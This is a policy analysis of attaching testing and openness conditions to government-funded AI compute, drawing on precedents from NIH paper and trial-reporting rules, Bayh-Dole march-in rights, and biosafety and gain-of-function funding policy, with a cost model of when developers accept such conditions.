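Evaluators embedded in a company can watch a model develop and see how managers respond to warnings, which a government team cannot do in 30 days at the end of development. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the embedded evaluators are probably more useful than a testing condition. But they are there by invitation, and a small company using a public supercomputer is unlikely to have any. One or two testers assigned to the supercomputer could instead follow its few largest projects from the start.

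The condition would therefore make the most difference at middle-sized developers and at laboratories that build biological models, because they have few outside testers. It would make the least difference at the companies with the most capable models, which already have testing agreements and do not need state-provided compute.

### Consent, capacity and the meaning of a pass

The legal argument for a testing condition is that developers consent to it. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the president could not have imposed mandatory preclearance without support from an existing or new statute. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. A compute program can avoid some of these difficulties, because a developer that dislikes the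 test can buy its own computing time.

Even when a developer consents to the conditions, an agency still needs legal authority for them and cannot use them to control unrelated speech. Consent is also less meaningful for a university with four GPUs than for a company with investors. That matters little if the developer only has to fill in a short form and allow an occasional 30-day test. A power to forbid publication would be much harsher, and would mainly affect the people least able to refuse it.

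A government can also get a developer's consent to testing without a compute contract. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* argues that existing powers let developers share models with CAISI voluntarily, and that doing so could spare them a public backlash. The advantage of a contract is that the developer cannot back out if the finished model turns out to be embarrassing or unusually valuable.

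Critics can fairly object that, for general language models today, the condition mostly reaches the developers least likely to be dangerous. The objection is weak for biology, where a modest compute allocation may be enough to build something new. It will also weaken for language models if the EU's gigafactories and South Korea's planned frontier program provide as much compute as intended. A testing duty would be easier to write into those programs now than to add after companies have signed up.

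Testing capacity is a more serious problem. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year. If each produced one model and two people spent four weeks testing it, the institute would need about 170 full-time staff. If a screen selected only ten models for testing, the institute would need two staff. The screen therefore matters far more than the institute's budget, and a badly chosen one could make the scheme unworkable.

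The program can supply the tester's computing power. Setting aside 2% of an allocation the size of the EU prize would provide roughly 120,000 GPU-hours, which should be plenty for prompting and fine-tuning a finished model. People who know enough about both AI and pathogens to interpret the results are harder to find. An institute with only a few of them may do more good by testing the next frontier model than a university's protein model. A compute contract should therefore let the institute decline a test without delaying the project.

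Finally, people may read a pass as an endorsement. A hospital that heard the government had tested Tern's model might assume its discharge letters were accurate, even though the testers had checked only whether it would help with cyberattacks or weapons. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticises government testing for being this narrow, and calls for independent researchers to examine privacy and information integrity as well.

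The contract could forbid Tern to advertise the result. The institute could also avoid the word "pass" and publish a short statement of which version it tested, for what, and for how long, which would help careful buyers. The funder may be even more tempted than Tern to advertise the result, because a ministry that has spent millions on a national model will want to announce that the model is safe. The same rule should apply to the ministry.

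## Conditions on publicly funded science: papers, trial results and patents

Most public compute programs are too new to show whether recipients keep their promises once the computing time has run out, but US research funders have a much longer record. Since 2005 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, has asked the scientists it funds to make their papers free to read, and most now do. A 2007 law requires researchers to report the results of many clinical trials, but the results often arrive late. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets an agency "march in" and license other companies to use inventions it funded, but no agency has ever done so.

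### Free access to papers

NIH funding leads to about 80,000 papers a year. Under NIH's public access policy, authors send each accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, a free online archive. Scientists generally want readers, so NIH at first only asked them to do this.

NIH's archive received few papers while deposit was voluntary. In the first eight months, it received 1,636 of the 43,000 papers that the policy covered, or about 4%, according to Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006). Over the whole voluntary period, up to December 2007, NIH collected 19%, as it reported in the Federal Register (2009). Congress then made deposit compulsory from April 2008, and within five months the monthly rate had risen to an estimated 56%.

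Poynder (2012) put compliance with NIH's open-access policy at 70% by the end of 2009 and only 75% in 2012. During those years NIH relied mainly on outreach to universities and publishers. It had done little or nothing to enforce the policy before announcing in November 2012 that it would start, according to The Scientist's *NIH to Enforce OA Policy*.

Most NIH grants last several years, and NIH pays them in annual instalments. Before each payment, the scientist must file a progress report that lists the papers from the grant, with an archive number for each. If a number is missing, NIH holds the payment until the scientist provides it.

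NIH began delaying payments in July 2013. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reported a jump in deposits in the first days of that month, so many scientists must have acted before they could lose any money. NIH did not count how many payments it delayed. According to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014), the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, withheld 63 payments in a year under a similar rule, and compliance with that rule rose too.

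In 2018 Larivière and Sugimoto compared 12 funders in North America and Europe whose rules covered about 1.3 million papers. As the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory summarises their results, about 90% of papers funded by NIH and Wellcome were free to read, compared with 23% for the funder with the lowest rate. The 90% also counts papers that were free on a journal's own site, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 75%. Medicine also has a central archive, which many other fields lack. Still, the two funders with the highest rates had both withheld money. If enforcement caused even half of the 15-point rise, it would account for 6,000 more free papers a year.

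Until 1 July 2025, NIH let authors keep a paper out of public view for up to 12 months after publication, but now it must be free immediately. Columbia University's *NIH Public Access Policy Changes* notes that this also applies to papers from earlier NIH grants. Scientists who do not comply may put current and future funding at risk, according to the University of Kansas' *Planning considerations for new NIH Public Access Policy*.

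No compliance rate for the 2025 rule seems to be public yet. It could be lower than before, because the rule removes the year in which only subscribers could read the paper, and the University of Kansas warns that publishers are responding in different ways. A scientist may want to comply but be barred by the journal's contract. A compute user with an openness condition could have the same problem if it built on a model whose licence does not allow it to publish a modified version.

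### Results of clinical trials

The 2007 law covers many trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. The organisation or scientist responsible must generally submit the results to a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the trial ending. In 2017 NIH extended this requirement to every trial it funds.

The penalties are much harsher than a delayed payment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine offenders $14,724 per study per day (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*). A report a year late could cost $5.4 million. The law also directs NIH to stop funding institutions whose researchers have not reported results.

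Early compliance was poor. Duke University researchers found that only 13.4% of eligible trials had reported on time (Medical Xpress, 2015). The rate was 17% for industry trials and 8.1% for NIH trials. By September 2019, 1,722 of 4,209 trials due to report (41%) had met the deadline, according to a study by DeVito and colleagues cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. Trials funded by US government bodies were again less likely to comply than industry trials. Companies may do better because they have staff for regulatory paperwork and need FDA approval for their next product.

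The most detailed evidence on NIH's own enforcement is *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). The auditors checked all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. NIH scientists had run half of them, and outside institutions such as universities had run the rest.

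| | NIH's own scientists | Outside institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with results due | 36 | 36 |
| Submitted on time | 20 | 15 |
| Submitted late | 11 | 1 |
| Not submitted | 5 | 20 |
| Late or missing trials for which NIH sent a notice | 15 of 16 | 1 of 21 |

NIH started reminding its own scientists about six months before the deadline. It sent outside institutions no reminders before the deadline, and the only one that got a notice afterwards was also the only one that submitted late rather than not at all. The sample is small, and NIH has more power over its employees than over a university, but the difference suggests that reminders and notices work. Some results may also have been missing because researchers found the database hard to use. By February 2022, researchers had submitted results for 14 of the 25 trials with missing results.

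Of the 37 researchers who missed the deadline, 21 started a new NIH-funded trial before reporting on the old one. An NIH official told the auditors that the agency did not restrict funding because that would stop money to the entire institution. The penalty was too large to use against a single late report, and the Department of Energy would likewise hesitate to end a data-centre lease over one late safety test.

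NIH then turned to smaller penalties. Harvard Catalyst's *NIH Toughens Enforcement of Delayed Clinical Trials Reporting*, a reprint of an article in *Science*, reports that the agency told two of its own researchers it would approve no more of their studies until they reported their overdue trial results, and they complied. Outside researchers must now prove that they have reported their results before they can file the progress report required for their next year's funding. Between July and November 2022, NIH brought 235 of them into compliance.

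In March 2023 NIH published figures for 530 trials it had funded at outside institutions, with results due from 2020 to 2022. Researchers had reported results for 96% of them, but only 37% on time. The on-time share rose from 28.6% in 2020 to 45% in 2022, and the average time to report fell from 740 days to 400, about five weeks past the deadline, according to Informa Connect's *NIH mulls “enforcement actions” for firms that miss trial result publication timelines*.

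The FDA has taken a softer approach. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). It turned down a petition to start imposing fines, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In mid-2026 its public list still showed no penalties (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*). The FDA sent two more formal notices in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

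In a 2026 press release, the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely overdue had no results in the database. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. NIH's comparable figure for outside trials was 4% in 2023. NIH uses its small penalty, while the FDA does not use its much larger one, and the gap is what one would expect if using a penalty mattered more than its size. However, the figures cover different trials and periods, so the gap does not measure the effect of enforcement.

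Unused fines may still have had some effect. Keyes and colleagues surveyed 162 academic institutions in 2023 and found that 68% had a policy on reporting results, up from 35% in an earlier survey. Staff time at the median institution had risen from less than half a day a week to half of a full-time post. Administrators use each annual increase in the maximum fine to remind researchers of the risk. But NIH had also sent more than 300 letters to institutions by 2025, and journalists had published the names of those with poor records, so the fines were only one source of pressure.

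### March-in rights

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a university or company that makes an invention with federal research money can keep the patent. In return, the agency that paid can require the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, sets out the legal test. The agency must show at least one of the following:

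- The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
- There is a health or safety need that the owner or its licensee is not reasonably meeting.
- Federal regulations specify requirements for public use that the owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its agreement to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained such an agreement or a waiver.

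Most of the argument has been about drug prices. The Act defines practical use to include making an invention's benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". Some groups say a drug few people can afford fails this test, while others say Congress never meant the Act to control prices (Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*).

Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in and have refused them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate-cancer drug based on University of California research that HHS and the Defense Department had helped fund. The drug could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. One person GAO interviewed put the price in other rich countries at $30,000 to $57,000. HHS refused a petition in 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that march-in proceedings would take too long to lower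 the price effectively, given the time left on the patents. Delay would be an even bigger problem with an AI model, which may be out of date in a year or two.

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft framework that would have let agencies consider price under the first two criteria. The draft did not define an unreasonable price, and none of its three drug examples discussed price as a reason to march in. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported the draft, but all 52 from universities opposed it. Some of the agencies that helped write it also disagreed about price. As of December 2025, NIST had not finished the framework and had no timeline for finishing it. The Trump administration had not withdrawn it either, according to the American Institute of Physics.

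Even an agency that wanted to use the power against high prices could rarely do so. GAO cites a study of the 883 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 2022. Only 68 had any patent that disclosed federal support, and only 18 had that disclosure in all their patents. For the other 50, a competitor would also have needed licences to private patents, which the government cannot grant under Bayh-Dole.

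The closest any agency has come to marching in was on 8 August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard that his department had begun the process. *March-In Rights Revisited*, by the law firm Quarles, lists the alleged breaches: Harvard had been late to disclose inventions or claim ownership of them, had not given the required preference to US industry, and had not taken effective steps to put inventions to use. According to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, Lutnick planned to license Harvard's patents to others and, under a power separate from march-in, to take ownership of inventions that the university had not disclosed or claimed on time.

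The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration* reports that the administration also ordered a comprehensive review of Harvard's federally funded research. Harvard was then suing the government over cancelled grants. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act, responded that oversight must be "applied evenly", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). A month later Lutnick said he wanted the government to receive half of every university's profits from patents on federally funded research. Zhang and McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that this would seemingly violate the Act. GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights, so the letter had apparently not led to a compulsory licence by then.

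### Can an unused power work?

March-in rights may be an empty threat. Agencies have refused to use them a dozen times in 45 years, so a drug company can reasonably assume that it will not lose a patent over its prices. The agencies also have little reason to use them, because they want companies to license their inventions and do not want to deter investors.

But march-in rights would also go unused if the threat of them made everyone comply. Several people told GAO that the rights give the government valuable leverage to get inventions onto the market. University licences typically include deadlines for development and sales, and a university can end the licence of a company that misses them. One official said the university rarely has to intervene. This is weak evidence that march-in rights work, though, because universities earn royalties only if products sell, so they would probably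 set such deadlines anyway.

The universities' comments on the draft framework are better evidence that companies take the power seriously. More than half warned that price-based march-in would make inventions harder to license, which would happen only if companies thought an agency might use the power. But the universities opposed the proposal, so they had reason to exaggerate.

The threat of marching in probably has some effect on companies that might otherwise leave an invention unused, since non-use is the clearest ground for marching in and a new licensee could solve the problem. It probably has very little effect on prices, because agencies have refused every petition. NIH's threat to delay payments, by contrast, may work well enough that the agency rarely needs to carry it out, because scientists know exactly what will trigger it and have seen colleagues lose money.

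### The 2025 grant cuts

Withholding research money can also force universities to accept demands that have little to do with the research. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of grants and contracts at Columbia University, saying the university had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. In July Columbia agreed to pay the government more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor, and the government agreed to restore most of the grants.

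Harvard, which has a much larger endowment, refused a list of government demands in April 2025 that included an audit of the range of opinion on campus and changes to its governance, hiring and admissions. The government froze about $2.2 billion of its grants the same day. In September a federal judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Harvard for protected speech and had ignored the procedures that civil-rights law requires before cutting off funds. The government appealed.

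Other recipients had less success. NIH had also cancelled hundreds of grants on subjects the administration opposed, such as diversity and gender identity. A judge ordered NIH to restore many of them, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the cancellations stand while the case continued. The majority thought that claims over cancelled grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to resume a grant. Of 11,008 NIH-funded trials between February and August 2025, 383 lost their grants, some while still recruiting patients, according to a study by Patel and colleagues covered in HealthDay's *Grant Funding Disruptions Affect One in 30 Clinical Trials* (2025).

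A government could put the same pressure on universities that depend on public compute. Their legal position might be worse, because an allocation often lasts only three to twelve months. Harvard waited almost five months for its ruling, and a six-month allocation would be nearly over by then. A contract could reduce the risk by listing the only grounds on which the host may suspend an account, and by extending the allocation if an independent reviewer finds that the suspension was wrong.

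### What predicted compliance, and what carries over to compute

Scientists complied best when the funder could easily check the output, when a modest penalty followed automatically, and when they needed more money from the same funder. The rule on papers has met all three conditions since 2013. The output required by NIH's trial-reporting rule was always easy to check, but compliance improved when NIH began to follow up on missing results and make the next payment depend on reporting. March-in meets none of the conditions. An agency has to investigate whether the invention came from its grant and whether the owner's efforts were adequate, then decide whether to start a long proceeding against an owner that may not need its money.

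Openness conditions on compute could work much like the rule on papers, with the funder refusing the next allocation until the model's weights are online. The condition has to be specific, though. A computer can't check whether a team has published "to the extent possible", as NAIRR requests.

A developer can lose much more by publishing model weights than a scientist loses by depositing a paper. Scientists want people to read their work, so delaying a payment is enough to make them deposit a paper they had forgotten about. A company that plans to sell its model needs a stronger reason to publish the weights. It may also need public compute only once, whereas many medical researchers apply to NIH throughout their careers.

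The trial-reporting record is more discouraging for testing conditions. NIH eventually got results from 96% of the outside trials, but most came late. Doctors can still use a late trial report, but a testing condition, like a biosafety rule, has to be met on time.

March-in also depends on the rule that a patent must describe the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, so a licence may be all that a competitor needs. A licence to use a private model's weights is useless without the files, which are secret. A government that wanted a similar right over models trained on its machines would have to require developers to deposit a copy of the weights before their computing time ended, and would then have to keep that copy secure.

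## Conditions on publicly funded biology: recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens

US biologists have had to meet safety conditions to get federal research money since 1976, when NIH issued rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One NIH grant for such work now brings all of an institution's recombinant research under those rules, whoever pays for it. The rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous have been much less stable. Since 2014 the government has paused funding, introduced two review systems and then replaced them with a ban on funding the riskiest experiments.

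### The 1976 Guidelines

Scientists themselves asked for the first rules. In the early 1970s, some worried that a harmless bacterium given new genes might cause disease, and a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended postponing certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and proposed matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. NIH turned their report into the Guidelines (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

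The Guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory with open benches to a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment meant working with organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory.

The current version, from NIH (2024), first sorts organisms into four risk groups, from those that do not make healthy adults ill to those that cause serious or lethal diseases that usually have no treatment. The scientist then adjusts the containment level for the planned experiment. Dengue virus, for example, is in the second group, but studying how it spreads between animals requires stricter containment than growing it in a dish.

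Each institution must have a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. The committee checks the scientist's risk assessment, the laboratory and staff training. Many experiments need its approval before they start, and a few also need approval from NIH. Some low-risk work requires only a notice to the committee, and some is exempt. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of committee meetings, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*.

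### How one grant covers a whole institution

The 1976 version of the NIH Guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then adopted the Guidelines for their own grants, and later versions extended them to whole institutions. If one laboratory at a university has an NIH grant for recombinant DNA research, another that does such research with a drug company's money must follow the same rules.

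If the second laboratory breaks them, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant research anywhere in the university. It can also require the university to get NIH's approval before starting any recombinant project. Requiring approval is a useful intermediate penalty because the work can continue, but the university loses the right to supervise itself.

A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the Guidelines and cover naturally occurring pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms. Any NIH funding would bring an institution's biohazard research under the policy, even if the grant was for something else. Before doing the work, the institution would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which it would have to renew at least every four years. The comment period closed in October 2026.

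The draft is less strict about low-risk research. A single committee member could approve some of it, which the current rules do not allow, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Institutions would have to tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours and publish reports of minor ones. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new data centre, and NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless someone was infected or something escaped.

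### Companies that followed the rules voluntarily

Companies without NIH money for recombinant DNA research never had to follow the Guidelines, but Johnson reported in 1982 that most had decided to comply. Many also sent NIH information about their projects and asked for approval.

Companies had several reasons to follow the Guidelines. Congress was considering bills in 1977 and 1978 that ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium, so a company that ignored the Guidelines would have strengthened the case for a law. Some cities and states had passed their own rules. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on everyone in the city. A company that ignored the accepted standard and caused an accident would also have found it hard to defend itself in court.

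Compliance soon became easier too. By 1978 NIH had concluded that the original rules were unnecessarily strict. About 80% of studies used one weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and by July 1981 NIH had exempted research with that strain. NIH also protects trade secrets that companies submit voluntarily, and will tell a company in advance whether NIH would have to release a document to the public.

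There is little evidence of how well companies followed the rules. Johnson reports what they decided to do, and NIH had no power to punish a private company that did something else. The absence of a known disaster doesn't show that they complied, because many scientists had by then concluded that the early estimates of risk were exaggerated, and even careless companies might have had no serious accidents.

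Scientists bound by the Guidelines sometimes broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university committee's approval, and NIH penalized him by cutting some of his funding.

### Pathogen research from 2014 to 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. Critics think the knowledge is not worth the risk of an accident.

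In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 NIH projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS introduced a review framework. The funding agency had to refer a proposal to a department-level panel if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. By January 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Few projects may have met the definition, but GAO found that HHS had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, which left the funding agency to decide which proposals the panel saw. An agency that wants to fund a proposal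 is a poor judge of whether the work needs a stricter review.

The framework also did not cover work that HHS was not asked to fund. In 2022 scientists at Boston University attached the spike protein of the omicron variant to the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while the original strain killed all of them. The university said it had not needed NIH's clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself. Its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. The Guidelines' whole-institution rule therefore ensured a local review, but the federal panel never reviewed the project.

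The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. It would have required scientists to identify risky projects and their institutions to check them, with a federal review for the most dangerous. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The order also introduced a much harsher penalty, under which a recipient that broke the rules could lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

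### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was more than ten months late. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. The government will not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful.

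A project that only might produce such an outcome can get funding after an independent federal body reviews it, normally within 90 days. The scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and the institution must certify the answer. The review body may audit up to 25% of the proposals whose scientists answered no. These rules address the main weakness of the 2017 framework, which let a funding agency keep a project from the reviewers by not referring it.

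If funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report the danger can also face the five-year bar. That may be too harsh for an honest mistake, and it gives scientists a reason not to look closely at ambiguous results.

The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for detailed guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review process are in place. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

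The main dispute is over the definitions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and would prefer spending on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

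Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy therefore wouldn't prevent a university from using a public supercomputer to train a model to design new viruses, but it would apply if the university proposed to make one of those viruses. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

The table compares how far each set of rules reaches.

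| Rules | Research with the relevant federal money | Other research at the same institution | Institutions without that money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Must comply | Must comply | Encouraged to comply |
| 2017 framework | Federal review if the agency refers it | Not covered | Not covered |
| July 2026 policy | Most dangerous work banned | Must assess it and report risky work each year | Encouraged to comply, and failure may affect later funding |

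The 2026 policy is thus weaker than the Guidelines in how it treats privately funded research at universities. A university must tell the government about a dangerous experiment that a foundation is paying for, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

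In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the planned experiments, which combined parts of different coronaviruses, came under the funding pause. NIH decided they did not, but it required EcoHealth to stop experiments with any hybrid virus that grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was based on, and to report the results immediately.

The condition was specific and measurable, but NIH relied on EcoHealth to say when the limit had been passed, and EcoHealth relied on Wuhan for the data. EcoHealth's report on the year to May 2019 was due that September. NIH did not ask for it until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it in August, 22 months late. The report showed that mice infected with a hybrid virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original one.

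NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have reported this result immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in its 2018 report without objection from NIH, and that the difference in viral growth had disappeared by the end of the experiment. It also said that NIH's reporting system had locked it out in 2019, which NIH could not confirm. According to NIH, the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

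The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the dispute. NIH asked for them in November 2021, but the Wuhan institute never provided them, and NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022. The whole-institution rule would not have helped, because outside the United States the Guidelines generally cover only research that NIH supports.

In January 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General published an audit of three EcoHealth awards worth about $8 million. The office concluded that NIH had recognised the risks but had not monitored the work effectively, and that EcoHealth had not ensured access to the Wuhan Institute of Virology's records. It also criticised NIH for cancelling the grant in April 2020 without a valid reason or the required information on how to appeal. The financial problems were minor, with about $89,000 in ineligible costs.

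In September 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the missing report was due, it barred EcoHealth for five years. This penalty, called debarment, generally covers grants and contracts from every federal agency, so it is devastating for a nonprofit that depends on federal grants. But it came too late to influence the experiments. NIH might have seen the results in 2019 if it had withheld the next payment when the report was a month late, as it does for missing papers.

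### What could carry over to compute

A compute program could copy the whole-institution rule. If Tern, the hypothetical start-up, accepted free hours on those terms, it would have to secure and test its other models too, including any it trained entirely on rented chips. It could not avoid the conditions on those models by using the free hours only for experiments.

NIH's rule applies as long as a university has such grants, but Tern's contract would have to state how long the duty lasts, perhaps two or three years. The duty should also cover only models above a certain level of risk. Otherwise, a company with fifty products would have to submit all of them in return for a few thousand GPU-hours, and would probably refuse.

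Local review would suit a machine with as many projects as Isambard-AI. A committee at the host or the user's university could approve harmless projects in minutes and send the few worrying ones to government testers. The committee would have the same conflict of interest as a biosafety committee, since its institution wants the project to go ahead. Outside members, published minutes and random audits of low-risk decisions would reduce the problem.

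AI committees would have a harder job in two respects. Biologists start from an agreed list of risk groups, but AI committees have no such list and would have to review each model again after training. Containment is also mostly meant to keep an organism inside the laboratory, whereas publishing a model's weights is closer to releasing the organism, and good security during training does not make that safer.

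The EcoHealth case suggests that the funder should secure access to records before work starts. A compute host's logs cover only work on its own machine, so the contract should require users to keep records of training they do elsewhere as well, and to hand them over before receiving more hours. Debarment could be the last resort for users who conceal their work. It would matter most to universities and to companies that sell to the government.

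### Privately funded work

A private laboratory with no federal money can still do most of the research that the 2026 policy bars the government from funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping that private research would take a new statute, and the policy leaves the options to a working group. Some laws already apply to laboratories regardless of funding. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, requires any laboratory that holds listed pathogens or toxins to register, accept inspections and report accidents. In 2007 the program suspended work with them at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report an infection, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. But the list covers known organisms and may miss a new one that a scientist creates from a harmless organism.

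The best argument for a law is that the danger to the public does not depend on who paid for the experiment. Funding conditions can push risky work towards private laboratories, where the government knows less about it. A law would be fairer to universities, which now follow rules that a competing company can ignore, and would still apply to an institution that stopped taking federal money.

The history of recombinant DNA is the best argument for caution. If Congress had passed a strict law in 1977, it would have fixed in statute precautions that scientists soon found excessive, whereas NIH revised its Guidelines repeatedly within five years. Broad definitions like those in the 2026 policy would also do more harm in a law covering every vaccine company, because companies could no longer avoid them by using their own money.

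However, a law does not have to contain the technical rules. A 1980 Senate bill would have required anyone not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work. Congress took no action on it, but the approach was sensible because the government would have learned what private laboratories were doing without having to decide in advance which experiments to forbid. A modern version could make notification and accident reports compulsory for everyone and let an agency update the list of experiments that need approval. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to notify the government of high-risk training runs on any machine, including machines that developers pay for themselves.

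## How much influence public computing power gives over leading developers

A developer that can pay for its own chips will not accept conditions whose burden outweighs the value of the public computing time, which limits what a government can ask for. In late 2026, the largest British allocation was worth about $4 million, while Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure.

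### When a developer accepts

The decision depends on three amounts:

- B, the value of the finished model to the developer
- P, the market price of the same computing time
- C, the cost of meeting the conditions, including delay, staff time and lost sales

A developer that accepts the public offer gains B − C. If it rents chips instead, it gains B − P, and if it drops the project, it gains nothing. It should therefore accept when

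C < P and C < B

Economists call this kind of test a participation constraint. A company that can afford to rent chips normally expects its model to be worth more than they cost, so P is the limit. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical start-up, expects its model to earn $5 million and could rent the hours for $2 million. It will accept conditions that cost it up to $2 million, and will rent if they cost more. If Tern has no investor, it cannot rent, so it would accept conditions that cost almost $5 million. The government therefore has the most influence over a developer that has a valuable project but cannot afford to rent chips.

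Conditions also vary greatly in cost. A four-week test might cost Tern $150,000 in salaries and delayed sales, whereas publishing the weights could cost it most of the $5 million. If Tern had an investor, it would agree to the test but refuse to publish.

The limit on how demanding the conditions can be is lower if the government pays only part of the bill. If a voucher covers half the price of the computing time, a developer will accept conditions only half as demanding as it would if the voucher covered the full price. Engineering help from the host, or publicity that attracts customers, raises the limit.

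### What an allocation is worth

An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^18 an hour. The largest allocation in the UK's 2026 open call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, therefore provides about 2 × 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s running for a year provide about 1.3 × 10^25, just above the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

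The table uses an H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour, the figure for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Price measures differ, and in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A start-up that wants chips for three months probably pays closer to the advertised price.

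| Compute | GPU-hours | Operations | Rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern's run | 700,000 | 1 × 10^24 | $2.1 million |
| Largest allocation in the UK's 2026 open call | 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 | $4.1 million |
| 1,024 H100s for six months, as offered to Korean teams | 4.5 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | $13 million |
| 1,000 H100s for a year | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | $26 million |
| Grok 4 | 350 million | 5 × 10^26 | $1 billion |

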